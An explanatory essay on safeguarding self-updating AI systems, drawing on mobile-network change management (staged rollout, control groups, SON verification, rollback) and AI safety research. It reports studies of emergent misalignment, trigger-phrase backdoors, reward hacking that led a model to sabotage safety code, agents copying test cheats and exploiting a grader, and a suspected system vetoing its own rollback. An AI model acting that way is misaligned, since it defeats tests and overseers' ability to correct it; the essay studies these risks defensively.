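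The control runs bear more directly on caps on weight change. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same flawed code produced almost no misalignment. Both runs used the same amount of training on nearly the same text and differed only in the assistant's apparent motive, so there is little reason to expect that the weights moved much further in one than in the other. In another run, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the questions contained that phrase. A cap on divergence would have missed this misalignment if no sampled prompt contained the phrase.

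*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a very small change can make a model misaligned. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. The rate was about 8 per cent in a model with only half a billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest addition that developers train, could also produce the effect. It leaves all the original weights frozen and adjusts one layer with a correction built from two lists of numbers. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the adapter has about 19,000 trainable numbers.

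So freezing nearly all the weights is a poor limit. That doesn't show whether a cap on total weight change would work, because training can change a few weights by a large amount. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, describes an attempt to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. The researchers succeeded only when they added a penalty for diverging from the original model on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a broadly misaligned model, which fitted the bad advice better for a given size of weight change. A tight cap on weight change might therefore favour the more harmful model.

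Slowing the training down may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task. None convincingly produced a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which might help a developer choose what to test.

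Small changes can also repair the damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that about 120 examples of good behaviour were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal. A strict limit on the pace of change would slow such repairs as much as it slows harmful changes.

These researchers chose harmful data on purpose. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code stayed aligned, and most ordinary updates are presumably more like the secure code. But a self-updating system learns from whatever its own operation produces, which can include its own cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real training tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had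 learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Composer's deliberate invalid tool calls were a much milder form of cheating, and nothing suggests that they had such effects, but they show that live training can reward cheating before anyone notices.

A small change can also destabilize a network. In the two-cell example, half a decibel can separate a stable pair of offsets from one that makes the cells pass phones back and forth. But each offset has only eleven possible values, so an engineer can test all 121 pairs beforehand and set the allowed range to exclude the unstable ones. Nobody has mapped which changes to a model's weights would cause similar instability.

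### Limits on behaviour

A natural alternative is to limit how much the system's behaviour may change, which can give a guarantee. If, for every prompt, the new version's probability of producing any given set of answers is within one percentage point of the reference version's, the chance of a harmful answer cannot have risen by more than one point.

This limit is hard to enforce through KL divergence, which guarantees only that the change in these probabilities is no larger than the square root of half the divergence. To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point, the divergence for a whole answer must not exceed 0.0002. Training on human feedback commonly moves a model by several units per answer, so a limit with this guarantee would rule out most of the training that developers now do.

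"For every prompt" is even harder to verify, because a developer can only test a sample, and an average over the sample hides rare changes. Suppose an update completely changes behaviour on one request in 10,000. The average would hardly move, but a model that handles 400 million requests a day, as Cursor's Tab did, would receive 40,000 such requests daily.

Developers could instead limit changes to the behaviours they care about most. However much the system's style or coding skill changes, they might require that it refuse at least 98 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests, never reveal a planted password, and ask before deleting files. These limits leave the system room to learn, and they stay fixed even if its behaviour gets worse. In the emergent misalignment experiments, they would have worked only if the developer had thought to test the coding model on unrelated topics, such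 as ruling the world. I would still prefer them to a cap on changes to the weights, which doesn't measure harm.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem for some years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a manufacturer to return for review before making a significant change to a device, which suits software that learns less well than devices that rarely change. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

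The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, calls for a plan that describes the planned modifications. The plan should include a protocol for how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It should also assess the benefits and risks by comparing each modified version of the device with the unmodified device as a baseline, and consider how the modifications affect one another.

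The modified device has to keep to its intended use, however many weights have changed. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper gave the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Retraining it to give fewer false alarms, without missing more real cases, could fall within the plan. If the manufacturer found that the software could also predict instability fifteen minutes ahead and wanted to claim this, it would need a new review, even if the new version were better, because prediction is a different function.

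The 2022 law also guards against changes accumulating from one device to the next. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. They may compare it only with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, not a later version changed under a plan.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

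The Act sets no numerical range, and for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider may therefore set its own limits without outside approval, whereas the FDA reviews the plan. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check which dates are in force before relying on the article.

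Both rules suit a system with one clear job, such as an alarm, whose makers can count missed emergencies and false alarms. A general-purpose assistant may have thousands of uses, so requiring that it "remains a helpful assistant" would exclude almost no changes. A developer could still write a plan for one kind of update, such as learning a company's file formats, and require a new review for anything else.

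### A fixed list of actions

A proposal from the networking industry limits what an AI agent may do and forbids it to change its own rules. The proposal, *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026), covers language models that diagnose and repair faults on routers and switches. Smith and Pai published it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, the form in which people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, so it has no IETF endorsement, and this first version expired in September 2026.

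In the draft, the language model only gives advice. Developers write a fixed registry of possible actions, and the operator approves some of them for its own network. The agent discards any suggestion that is not on both lists and checks each value against a permitted range. For example, the range for the cost that a router assigns to a link is 1 to 65,534. The value 65,535 has a special meaning and should need a person's approval. Under the default settings, a person would have to approve any change to this cost, even one within the range, because the draft uses routing changes as an example of high-risk actions.

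The agent also has rate limits, by default five actions an hour in total and three a day on any one target, such as a single connection to another router. It has to count its actions from a permanent log, so that restarting the agent does not reset the count. Smith and Pai also rule out repairs in which later steps depend on how earlier ones turn out, since the agent cannot reliably predict how the steps will interact.

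The draft forbids the agent to modify its own configuration, action lists or safety settings, or to accept such changes from the model. This is simpler than allowing self-modification within a set range, and is probably the better choice where an agent has no need to rewrite itself. Part of the agent can still change, however. It detects faults by comparing measurements with a learned baseline, and if that baseline drifts, the agent may repair things that are not broken. The draft therefore lets operators reset the baseline. It also requires them to review the whole framework when they adopt a new AI model.

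The action list applies no matter which model gives the advice, which is a considerable advantage over any limit on weights. But the default limits still allow up to 120 actions a day on one device, and every one of them could be wrong even if it is on the list and within its range.

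## Staged rollout

Operators try a permitted change on a small part of the live network first and extend it only if service there holds up, because a change can be within the limits and still be a bad one. The same approach partly works for AI systems, but ruling out rare harms takes very large trials, and agents that receive a change can influence agents that don't.

### From the laboratory to the whole network

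*A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes how a large mobile operator introduces changes. All four authors worked at AT&T, and operations teams had used their software, CORNET, to schedule more than 7 million changes over three years. Engineers plan and approve these changes, such as software upgrades and new configuration values, whereas a self-organizing network (SON) function makes its adjustments automatically.

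Engineers first test the change and its written procedure in a laboratory. They then apply the change to a small part of the live network, a step operators call the first field application. After several days of measurement, they decide whether to go ahead. If they do, they certify the change and extend it across the network in stages, usually between midnight and 6 a.m. On each base station, the software checks that the equipment is healthy, makes the change, compares performance before and after, and restores the old version if the comparison fails.

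The trial gets the closest scrutiny. Engineers typically check between 100 and 400 KPIs during a first field application, but fewer than 20 during the wider rollout. The yearly figures from CORNET show how many changes get through:

| | Software upgrades | Configuration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials a year | About 160 | About 200 |
| Nodes in each trial | Hundreds | Hundreds |
| Changes certified for rollout | About 16 | About 20 |
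| Nodes in each rollout | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Certified rollouts later rolled back | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 2 |

About nine in ten trials therefore end without a network-wide rollout, and very few of the changes that pass have to be rolled back. This is good evidence that field trials catch problems that laboratories miss, since all these changes had already gone through laboratory testing.

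*CIPAT*, a 2026 study of a national US network by Patel, Ge and colleagues, also found that operators roll out only a small fraction of the configuration changes they try, often because a change fails to deliver the expected improvement. The rollback figure therefore does not mean that nine changes in ten were harmful. It also leaves out some problems, because engineers who halt a rollout may fix the fault with a patch instead of going back, and on a few occasions they halted the rollout only at the stations with the faulty configuration and continued elsewhere.

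Staged rollout is slow. Across more than 60,000 mobile network nodes, an average software upgrade took 63 nightly maintenance windows and an average configuration change took 35. At one update every five hours, Cursor's Composer could go through about 300 updates in 63 days.

The practice is also only as good as the operator's discipline. On 22 February 2024 an outage on AT&T's mobile network lasted at least twelve hours and affected users in all 50 states. In the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the US telecommunications regulator concluded that established industry practices would probably have prevented the outage or made it less severe. The notice lists them:

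- validate a change in a laboratory that simulates the target network and its load before the first use in the field,
- verify complex configuration changes before committing them, and test again afterwards,
- have a documented plan for backing out, and
- make sure that staff and contractors follow the written procedure.

The notice also says errors got through in recent outages because checks such as peer review were missing. It is a reminder rather than a binding rule, and its practices were all nearly a decade old or older. AT&T's researchers had described a careful process three years before the outage, but a staged process protects a network only from the changes that go through it.

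### What would have happened anyway

Engineers cannot judge a trial just by comparing service before and after. Patel and colleagues show that data speed shifted in one cell when a snowstorm hit and in another when the holiday season began, although nobody had changed either cell's settings. In their work on Litmus, an earlier AT&T method, Mahimkar and colleagues point out that leaves growing on trees, students returning to a university town and a big match at a stadium can also shift service.

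Litmus, which Mahimkar, Ge and colleagues (2013), in *Robust assessment of changes in cellular networks*, introduced, deals with this by adding a control group of similar base stations that do not get the change. CORNET uses the same idea. From the period before the change, the software estimates how a KPI in the changed group, S, follows the same KPI in the control group, C:

S = βC

After the change, it multiplies the control group's new values by β to predict what the changed group would have done without the change. The difference between the prediction and the measurement is the estimated effect.

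Suppose the trial stations deliver 24 megabits per second and the control stations deliver 20, so β is 1.2. Engineers make the change, and then it snows. The control stations fall to 15, which predicts 18 for the trial stations, but the trial stations deliver 19.5. Comparison with the control group therefore shows a gain of 1.5, although a before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 4.5.

A simpler method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the trial group's change. Here it would give a gain of only 0.5, because it assumes that the snow reduces both groups' figures by the same number of megabits rather than by the same proportion. Litmus did better than this method in its evaluation, according to notes on the conference talk published in Syslog, a University of Cambridge computing blog.

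One day's gain could still be luck, so CORNET applies a rank test to the whole series of predicted and measured values. The test checks whether the measurements are consistently higher or lower than the predictions. It uses the order of the values rather than their size, so one unusual day can't determine the result. Engineers labelled 60 effects of past changes, and CORNET's results matched all 60 labels.

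The method needs a control group of stations exposed to the same weather and events as the changed ones, so picking them entirely at random may not work, as Litmus's presenter acknowledged in answer to a question. CORNET can pick the control group automatically, for example by taking the nearest neighbours with the same hardware.

### Trying a function instead of a change

The same notes describe a trial of SON features that was under way when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. Service collapsed at stations both with and without the features, but the stations with them recovered faster, and the operator rolled the features out across the network.

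In that trial the operator tested the self-organizing network (SON) function as a whole. Once a SON function is on, it makes adjustments without a first field application for each one, and testing them individually would hardly be possible. *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions*, by Roy, Applegate and colleagues, covers two trials on 129 4G and 349 3G base stations, in which SON functions made hundreds of thousands of configuration changes over several days. The changes came so quickly, and so often to the same stations, that there was no quiet period to use as a baseline.

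Veracity learns how service quality normally depends on traffic, users' movement and radio conditions. It then uses the conditions after a change to predict the quality users would normally get, and compares this with what they got. In one trial, its results matched those of another method, Litmus, on all eight quality measures, but in the other they matched on only five. One of the three disagreements concerned 4G download speed, which had stayed flat. Litmus detected no effect, while Veracity detected an improvement because radio conditions had worsened and speeds should have dropped. The engineers investigated and concluded that Veracity was right.

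However, adjusting for conditions is safe only if the change could not have affected them. If a SON function tilts an antenna badly and creates interference, Veracity will predict poor service from the poor radio conditions and report that the change had no impact.

Developers of self-updating AI systems face the same choice between testing each update and testing the process that produces the updates. Testing the process takes much less work, and a trial can show that it worked well for a month on a particular group of users. But the trial is a reasonable guide to later behaviour only if the process stays the same, as a handover algorithm does. A model that has retrained itself 100 times since its trial may respond differently to the next batch of feedback.

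### A small trial in a varied network

Trials can also mislead because the base stations in them differ from the rest of the network. In *Reflection*, Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues compared about 250 settings on 8,000 4G base stations and found 747 distinct configurations. CORNET's users often saw a change behave as expected in the trial but unexpectedly in the wider rollout, because it interacted with a configuration the trial had not included.

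Suppose a change causes trouble only on a configuration found on 0.5 per cent of nodes. In a network of 60,000 nodes, that is 300 of them. If engineers pick 100 nodes at random for the trial, the chance that none has this configuration is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 61 per cent of such trials could not find the problem. Cutting this figure to 5 per cent would take about 600 nodes, but operators want to expose as few customers as possible to an unproven change. According to Qureshi and colleagues, a field trial may be limited to about 1 per cent of stations.

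Reflection makes better use of that budget by choosing stations that differ from one another as much as possible. It describes each station by features such as its hardware, software version, settings, traffic and terrain, and converts most of them to yes-or-no values. The distance between two stations is the number of features on which they differ. If the first station chosen is 000, the next should be 111, because comparing them gives some information about all three features. Each later choice is the combination farthest from its nearest match among those already chosen. This method tends to pick rare configurations early.

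The first phase uses 70 per cent of the budget to cover all the features. The software then looks for features that separate the stations where service got worse from the rest, and uses the remaining budget to vary only those features.

In one past upgrade, calls dropped because phones were sending duplicate measurements, which happened only under a particular configuration. Service got worse on 67 per cent of stations with that configuration and on 28 per cent of the others. At these rates, the result from a single station is weak evidence. Reflection therefore tries three stations of each combination, but at least one of the three would get worse about 96 per cent of the time with the fault and 63 per cent of the time without it, so the software has to pool the results from all stations that share a feature.

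When the researchers replayed this upgrade with a trial on 1 per cent of stations, Reflection's first phase included the true cause in its list of possible causes nearly every time. Choosing stations at random did much worse. The operator's usual practice of testing at busy sites did even worse, because the faulty configuration was more common at quiet sites.

The evidence that choosing sites this way leads to the true cause on a real network comes from only three past changes. In four other upgrades, the method gave the most accurate forecasts of where service would get worse, and it beat random selection on simulated data. But it can find a cause only among the features the operator records. A trial designed to include unusual stations also distorts the estimate of the average effect, so the operator has to reweight the results before using them to forecast the whole rollout.

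### Trials of AI systems

Unlike network operators, AI developers can test the old and new versions on exactly the same case. A base station can use only one handover trigger at a time, but two models can answer the same request. In a shadow run, the developer sends real requests to the new version without showing its answers to users.

OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how a candidate model will behave after release, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Its software takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's response in each with one from the candidate model, and searches the new responses for undesired behaviour. After release, OpenAI can measure the same behaviour to check the forecast.

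OpenAI tested this method on four GPT-5-series models using about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that, among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92 per cent of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time. Replayed conversations also look less like tests to the model, which matters because some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

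Shadow runs are hardest to do with agents that use tools, because their behaviour depends on files and other outside state that a replay has to imitate. Self-updating systems add another difficulty because they learn from how people respond, and users never see the answers produced in a shadow run. A shadow run can therefore test the current version, but it cannot show what that version would learn next.

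To compare a new version with the old one, the developer has to release the new version to a small share of users and keep the others on the old one, as Cursor did in its A/B test of Composer 1.5. AI developers have an advantage over mobile network operators here because they can assign millions of users at random. News events and holidays then affect both groups alike, so there is less need to model the relationship between the groups.

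However, users and their tasks are at least as varied as base stations. In 2025, three separate bugs worsened the responses of Anthropic's model Claude, which the company served on three kinds of hardware, each needing its own optimisations. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

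In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes, all of which the company had resolved by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change had reached a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. CORNET's scheduler is designed to avoid part of this problem by keeping different teams from changing the same node at the same time. A developer whose software updates weights, memory and scaffold separately needs a common schedule for all three, or it will struggle to tell which update caused a problem.

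Reflection's approach to choosing test sites should also help with AI. A developer could choose a trial that covers every hardware platform, the main languages and tools, and both short and long sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations tend to increase as an agent's memory grows, so a trial on only new accounts would miss the agents most at risk. But no list of conversation features is as complete as a network operator's record of its settings, and two agents with different memories in effect have different configurations.

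Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a slow decline, so the developer could also keep a small group of users on the reference version for months. The developer could then measure the total change since approval, but those users would miss any improvements in the meantime.

### How many conversations a rare harm takes

Trials are good at measuring common behaviour, but the worst harms may be very rare. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is

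(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each conversation independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So if a trial of n conversations produces no harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about three million conversations without harm.

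By the same rule, a random trial of 100 base stations that finds no problems can rule out only problems that affect more than about 3 per cent of the network. Operators can accept this limit because they keep watching during the rollout and can usually repair the damage from a badly configured station, but a harm that nobody can repair needs a much lower bound.

Three million conversations is also the best case. If one harm turns up, the developer needs about 4.7 million to support the same bound. If none turns up but the software that looks for harms catches only half of them, the developer needs six million. Conversations with the same user also tend to resemble one another, so three million conversations from 100,000 people contain less information than three million from different people.

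Showing that an update has made a rare harm more common is harder still. A developer would need roughly 19 million conversations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

OpenAI's replay method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). It therefore could not measure a harm that occurs once in a million messages.

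The largest services have enough traffic for such trials, but a self-updating system may not leave them enough time. If Cursor had limited each new version of Tab to 1 per cent of its 400 million daily requests, the version would have handled at most about 333,000 in the two hours before the next release. Finding no harmful responses in that sample would have ruled out only harmful-response rates above about one in 110,000. At that rate, the full service would produce about 3,600 harmful responses a day.

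Three million clean conversations with one version also don't count toward the next, unless the developer has a separate reason to believe that the update could not have affected the harm in question. A bound calculated from ordinary traffic doesn't cover people who deliberately search for ways to make the system fail.

### When the two groups affect each other

All these comparisons assume that a change to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false in mobile networks. When a SON function tilts an antenna, the change may also affect neighbouring cells, so Roy and colleagues include them in the area they assess.

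Suppose a cell and its neighbour each drop 2 per cent of calls. A load-balancing change moves phones from the first to the second, and the rates become 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. If the neighbour is the control, the change appears to have cut the rate of dropped calls by one percentage point, even though the total number of dropped calls has barely changed, provided both cells handle about the same number of calls.

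A change to a cell is most likely to disturb its nearest neighbours, so they can be poor controls even though they share its weather and crowds. For a change to handovers or antennas, the operator should treat the cell and its neighbours as one unit and look for controls further away, although these will be less similar.

AI agents can affect one another if they share files, messages or memory. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how far cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

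Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

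In a trial, this kind of spread would hide harm rather than exaggerate a benefit. Suppose a developer gives an update to a few agents in a shared workspace and the update makes them cheat. If the other agents copy them, both groups will soon cheat at similar rates, and comparing them won't reveal the harm.

A fault can spread quickly among AI agents. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

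Rejecting bad work may not stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well. A gate that rejects a change may also need to hide it from other agents, although Vaid did not test whether that works. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the large networks at 12 per cent instead of 30, but they worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

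The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating also spread only weakly through written notes. Among new agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent when the earlier agent had seen an empty record. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread on its own.

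Testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate the effects of their interactions. A developer should give the trial group its own memory, files and message channels, and should assign whole teams rather than individual agents to the old or the new version. Trials of rare harms then need to be much larger, because agents that share a library no longer count as independent. Three million agents in teams of 100 make only 30,000 teams, and if none of them fails, the developer has ruled out only team-wide failures that affect more than about one team in 10,000.

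## Automatic rollback

Some harmful changes get through a field trial, and SON functions adjust settings without one, so the operator has to rely on rollback to an earlier configuration. Restoring a setting is easy, but finding out which one to restore is harder. Rollback also doesn't repair the damage the change did in the meantime, which is usually minor for a handover trigger but can be serious for an AI agent.

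### Scoring a cell

Researchers call the automatic version SON verification. As *A Graph Coloring Approach for Scheduling Undo Actions* explains, a coordinator that vets changes beforehand usually has rules only for known conflicts, and does not look at what the approved changes do to the network. Verification starts from the results, in three steps:

1. Group each changed cell with the neighbours it may have affected, usually all the cells to which it can hand over phones. This group is the verification area.
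2. Score the area's KPIs against their expected values.
3. If the area is doing badly, undo the changes most likely to be responsible by restoring an earlier, stable configuration.

For the second step, Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016), use the z-score, which is the distance of a value from the average in standard deviations. In their example, a cell completes 99.9, 99.9, 99.1, 99.7, 99.8 and 99.6 per cent of its handovers during a training period, and then only 90.2 per cent. The seven values have an average of 98.31 and a standard deviation of 3.59, so the score of the last one is

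(90.2 − 98.31) / 3.59 = −2.26

This looks like a useful alarm, but the scale has almost run out. The new value is one of the seven that determine the average and the standard deviation, so a worse result also increases the number by which the formula divides. With n values, the lowest possible score is

−(n − 1) / √n

which is −2.27 for seven values. If the cell had failed every single handover, it would have scored −2.27 instead of −2.26.

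Leaving the new value out of the calculation solves the problem. Against the six training values alone, 90.2 per cent would score −31 and total failure would score −331. More training data also helps, even if the new value is included. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa trained their simulation for 70 rounds, and if each round supplied one value, the lowest possible score would be about −8.3. An AI developer who compared a new version with the last three releases and included the new version in the calculation would have only four values, and no failure could score below −1.5.

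The software reverses the sign for KPIs that count failures, such as the ping-pong rate, so that a negative score always means worse service. It then averages the KPI scores into one score for the cell, x, and smooths this over time:

I(t) = αx(t) + (1 − α)I(t − 1)

I is the smoothed indicator, and α is the weight of the newest score. In the simulation, α was 0.2 for scores within one standard deviation of normal, 0.4 for scores between one and two standard deviations away, and 0.8 for scores beyond that, so unusual scores counted for more. When the average indicator across the area falls below −1.75, the verifier checks whether to undo changes.

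In an area with a single cell whose indicator starts at 0, one score of −2.5 lowers the indicator to −2.0 and triggers the check at once. Scores of −1.9 trigger it only after five rounds, which is more than eight hours at the simulation's 100 minutes a round. A cell that stays at −1.7 never triggers it. Averaging across an area can also hide a serious local failure. If one cell in five is at −8 and the others are normal, the average is −1.6 and the verifier does nothing.

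### What the simulation tested

Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa tested the indicator in a simulated 4G network of 32 cells, with 1,500 users walking around an area of 50 square kilometres. They gave nine cells outdated antenna and power settings, then let three SON functions adjust antenna tilt, power and handovers to improve performance. They ran the simulation seven times, with 12 rounds in each run, and compared the indicator with two earlier verification methods that did not smooth the scores.

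The SON functions made service temporarily worse while they tried new settings. Both earlier methods responded with undo requests, and the average scores in the two areas where the functions concentrated fluctuated until the last round and did not return to normal. The smoothed indicator gave the best scores of the three methods. After the fourth round, the indicator never fell below the threshold in either area, so the verifier did not interfere with the functions.

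The result is good evidence that hasty rollback can do damage. It is much weaker evidence that the indicator would catch a bad change, because switching the verifier off after the fourth round would have produced the same result in those two areas. Testing whether the indicator catches bad changes would require runs in which a function makes a lasting mistake.

### How long to watch

The observation window is how long the operator watches a change before accepting or undoing it. If the window is too short, the verifier reacts to random variation and to the temporary losses that come with useful exploration. The motorway cell in the earlier example had 60 failed handovers a day, or 2.5 an hour. A change that increased failures by half would add only about one an hour, too few to distinguish from random variation after the first hour. After a full day, the increase from 60 failures to 90 would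 be fairly clear.

A longer verification window exposes customers to bad service for longer and makes the cause harder to find. If SON functions change one setting per round in each of six cells, the verifier has six possible causes to check after one round and 72 after twelve.

The operator cannot always choose the window freely, either. Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues write in *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* that significant changes in some KPIs appear only when enough people are using the network, such as at peak hours on a weekday. Operators usually make planned changes after midnight, so they may have to wait most of a day for useful data.

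CORNET, AT&T's software for managing planned changes, monitors for degradation over several time windows at once. Mahimkar and colleagues report that it can detect massive degradations within minutes and subtle ones over days. This seems better than looking for one ideal window length, since it doesn't take a day of data to detect that a change has cut off every call.

Self-updating AI systems make the choice harder because their updates build on one another. A mobile operator can often undo a change in one cell and keep a later change in another, but a developer who finds a fault in one version of a model's weights normally has to discard every version trained from it too. At Composer's five-hour cycle, one day of observation spans nearly five releases. If a fault appears late in a long observation window, the developer therefore loses the good updates made since the faulty one, as well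 as time.

### Which change to undo

Sometimes the verifier can detect that service has deteriorated but not which change to undo. In one of Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's examples, cells 1, 3 and 5 each receive a new setting, and service then gets worse in cells 2 and 4. Cell 2 is a neighbour of cells 1 and 3, and cell 4 is a neighbour of all three changed cells. The three verification areas overlap, so any of the three changes could be the cause. Researchers call this a verification collision.

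Undoing all three changes would probably restore service, but it might also discard two good ones, and the operator wouldn't learn which one was bad. The operator could instead undo the change most likely to be at fault, check the effect, and go on to the next if necessary. That could take three slots in the correction window, the time set aside for undoing changes, and in a crowded area the operator may not have that long. *A constraint optimization-based resolution of verification collisions in self-organizing networks* (Tsvetkov, Carle and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to decide which undo requests to combine when there are too few slots.

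The undo plan for a real 4G network on one day in November 2013 had 166 actions in its first slot and two in its second. Tsvetkov and colleagues warn that so many undo actions make the verifier more likely to reverse good changes, especially if cells are also switching on and off to save energy. When a cell switches off, its neighbours' KPIs may shift, and the verifier may attribute the shift to a recent, harmless change of settings.

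Some problems are not caused by a change, so there is nothing to undo. For example, a cell near a stadium gets far more connection attempts than usual during an event, and the remedy is to switch on extra cells. *Verification of Autonomic Actions in Mobile Communication Networks* (Tsvetkov, 2017) therefore allows the corrective plan to turn cells on or off as well as restore old settings.

Rollback also leaves the system that proposed the change as it was. If a SON function receives the same measurements after an undo, it may well make the same change again. Live training has the same weakness. If Cursor had only restored older weights when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, the next rounds of training would probably have taught it to make them again, because the reward still favoured them.

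For 5G, Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa suggest that the verifier notify SON functions before it undoes a change. A function could block the undo if it needed more steps to reach its target, provided it reported which settings it was adjusting and how long it would take. This is reasonable for a handover algorithm, which cannot exaggerate its needs, but it would be a poor rule for an AI system that might have learned to protect its own updates, because the system under suspicion could veto the rollback.

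### How much is automatic in practice

The best evidence that SON changes can be undone automatically comes from simulations and from undo plans computed from real network data. In live networks, automation is more advanced for planned changes. CORNET can automatically reverse a failed upgrade on a single base station, but for the network as a whole, it reports its findings and the operations teams decide whether to continue.

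Mahimkar and colleagues say that a rollback based on "very subtle degradations" still needs manual input. The risks they list for complete automation are unnecessary halts after false alarms, overcautious and slow rollouts, and late alerts if the automation goes wrong. Operators were also reluctant at first to trust a system they did not fully understand, so the team introduced it in stages.

Rollback also needs a working connection to the equipment. A couple of times, software deployments on AT&T's customer routers failed because of a remote login problem, and engineers had to deal with them by hand. Mahimkar and colleagues concluded that operators need a means of access that does not depend on the normal one. An AI developer should likewise keep the rollback tool outside the scaffold that the agent can edit, because a bad edit could otherwise disable the tool needed to reverse it.

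### The AT&T outage of February 2024

AT&T's nationwide outage shows how little a successful rollback may achieve by itself. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an employee added new equipment to the live network at 2:42 a.m. Central time, during routine night maintenance, to expand capacity. Another employee had configured the equipment wrongly. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the work first, but nobody did, and no control stopped the employee from adding the equipment without approval.

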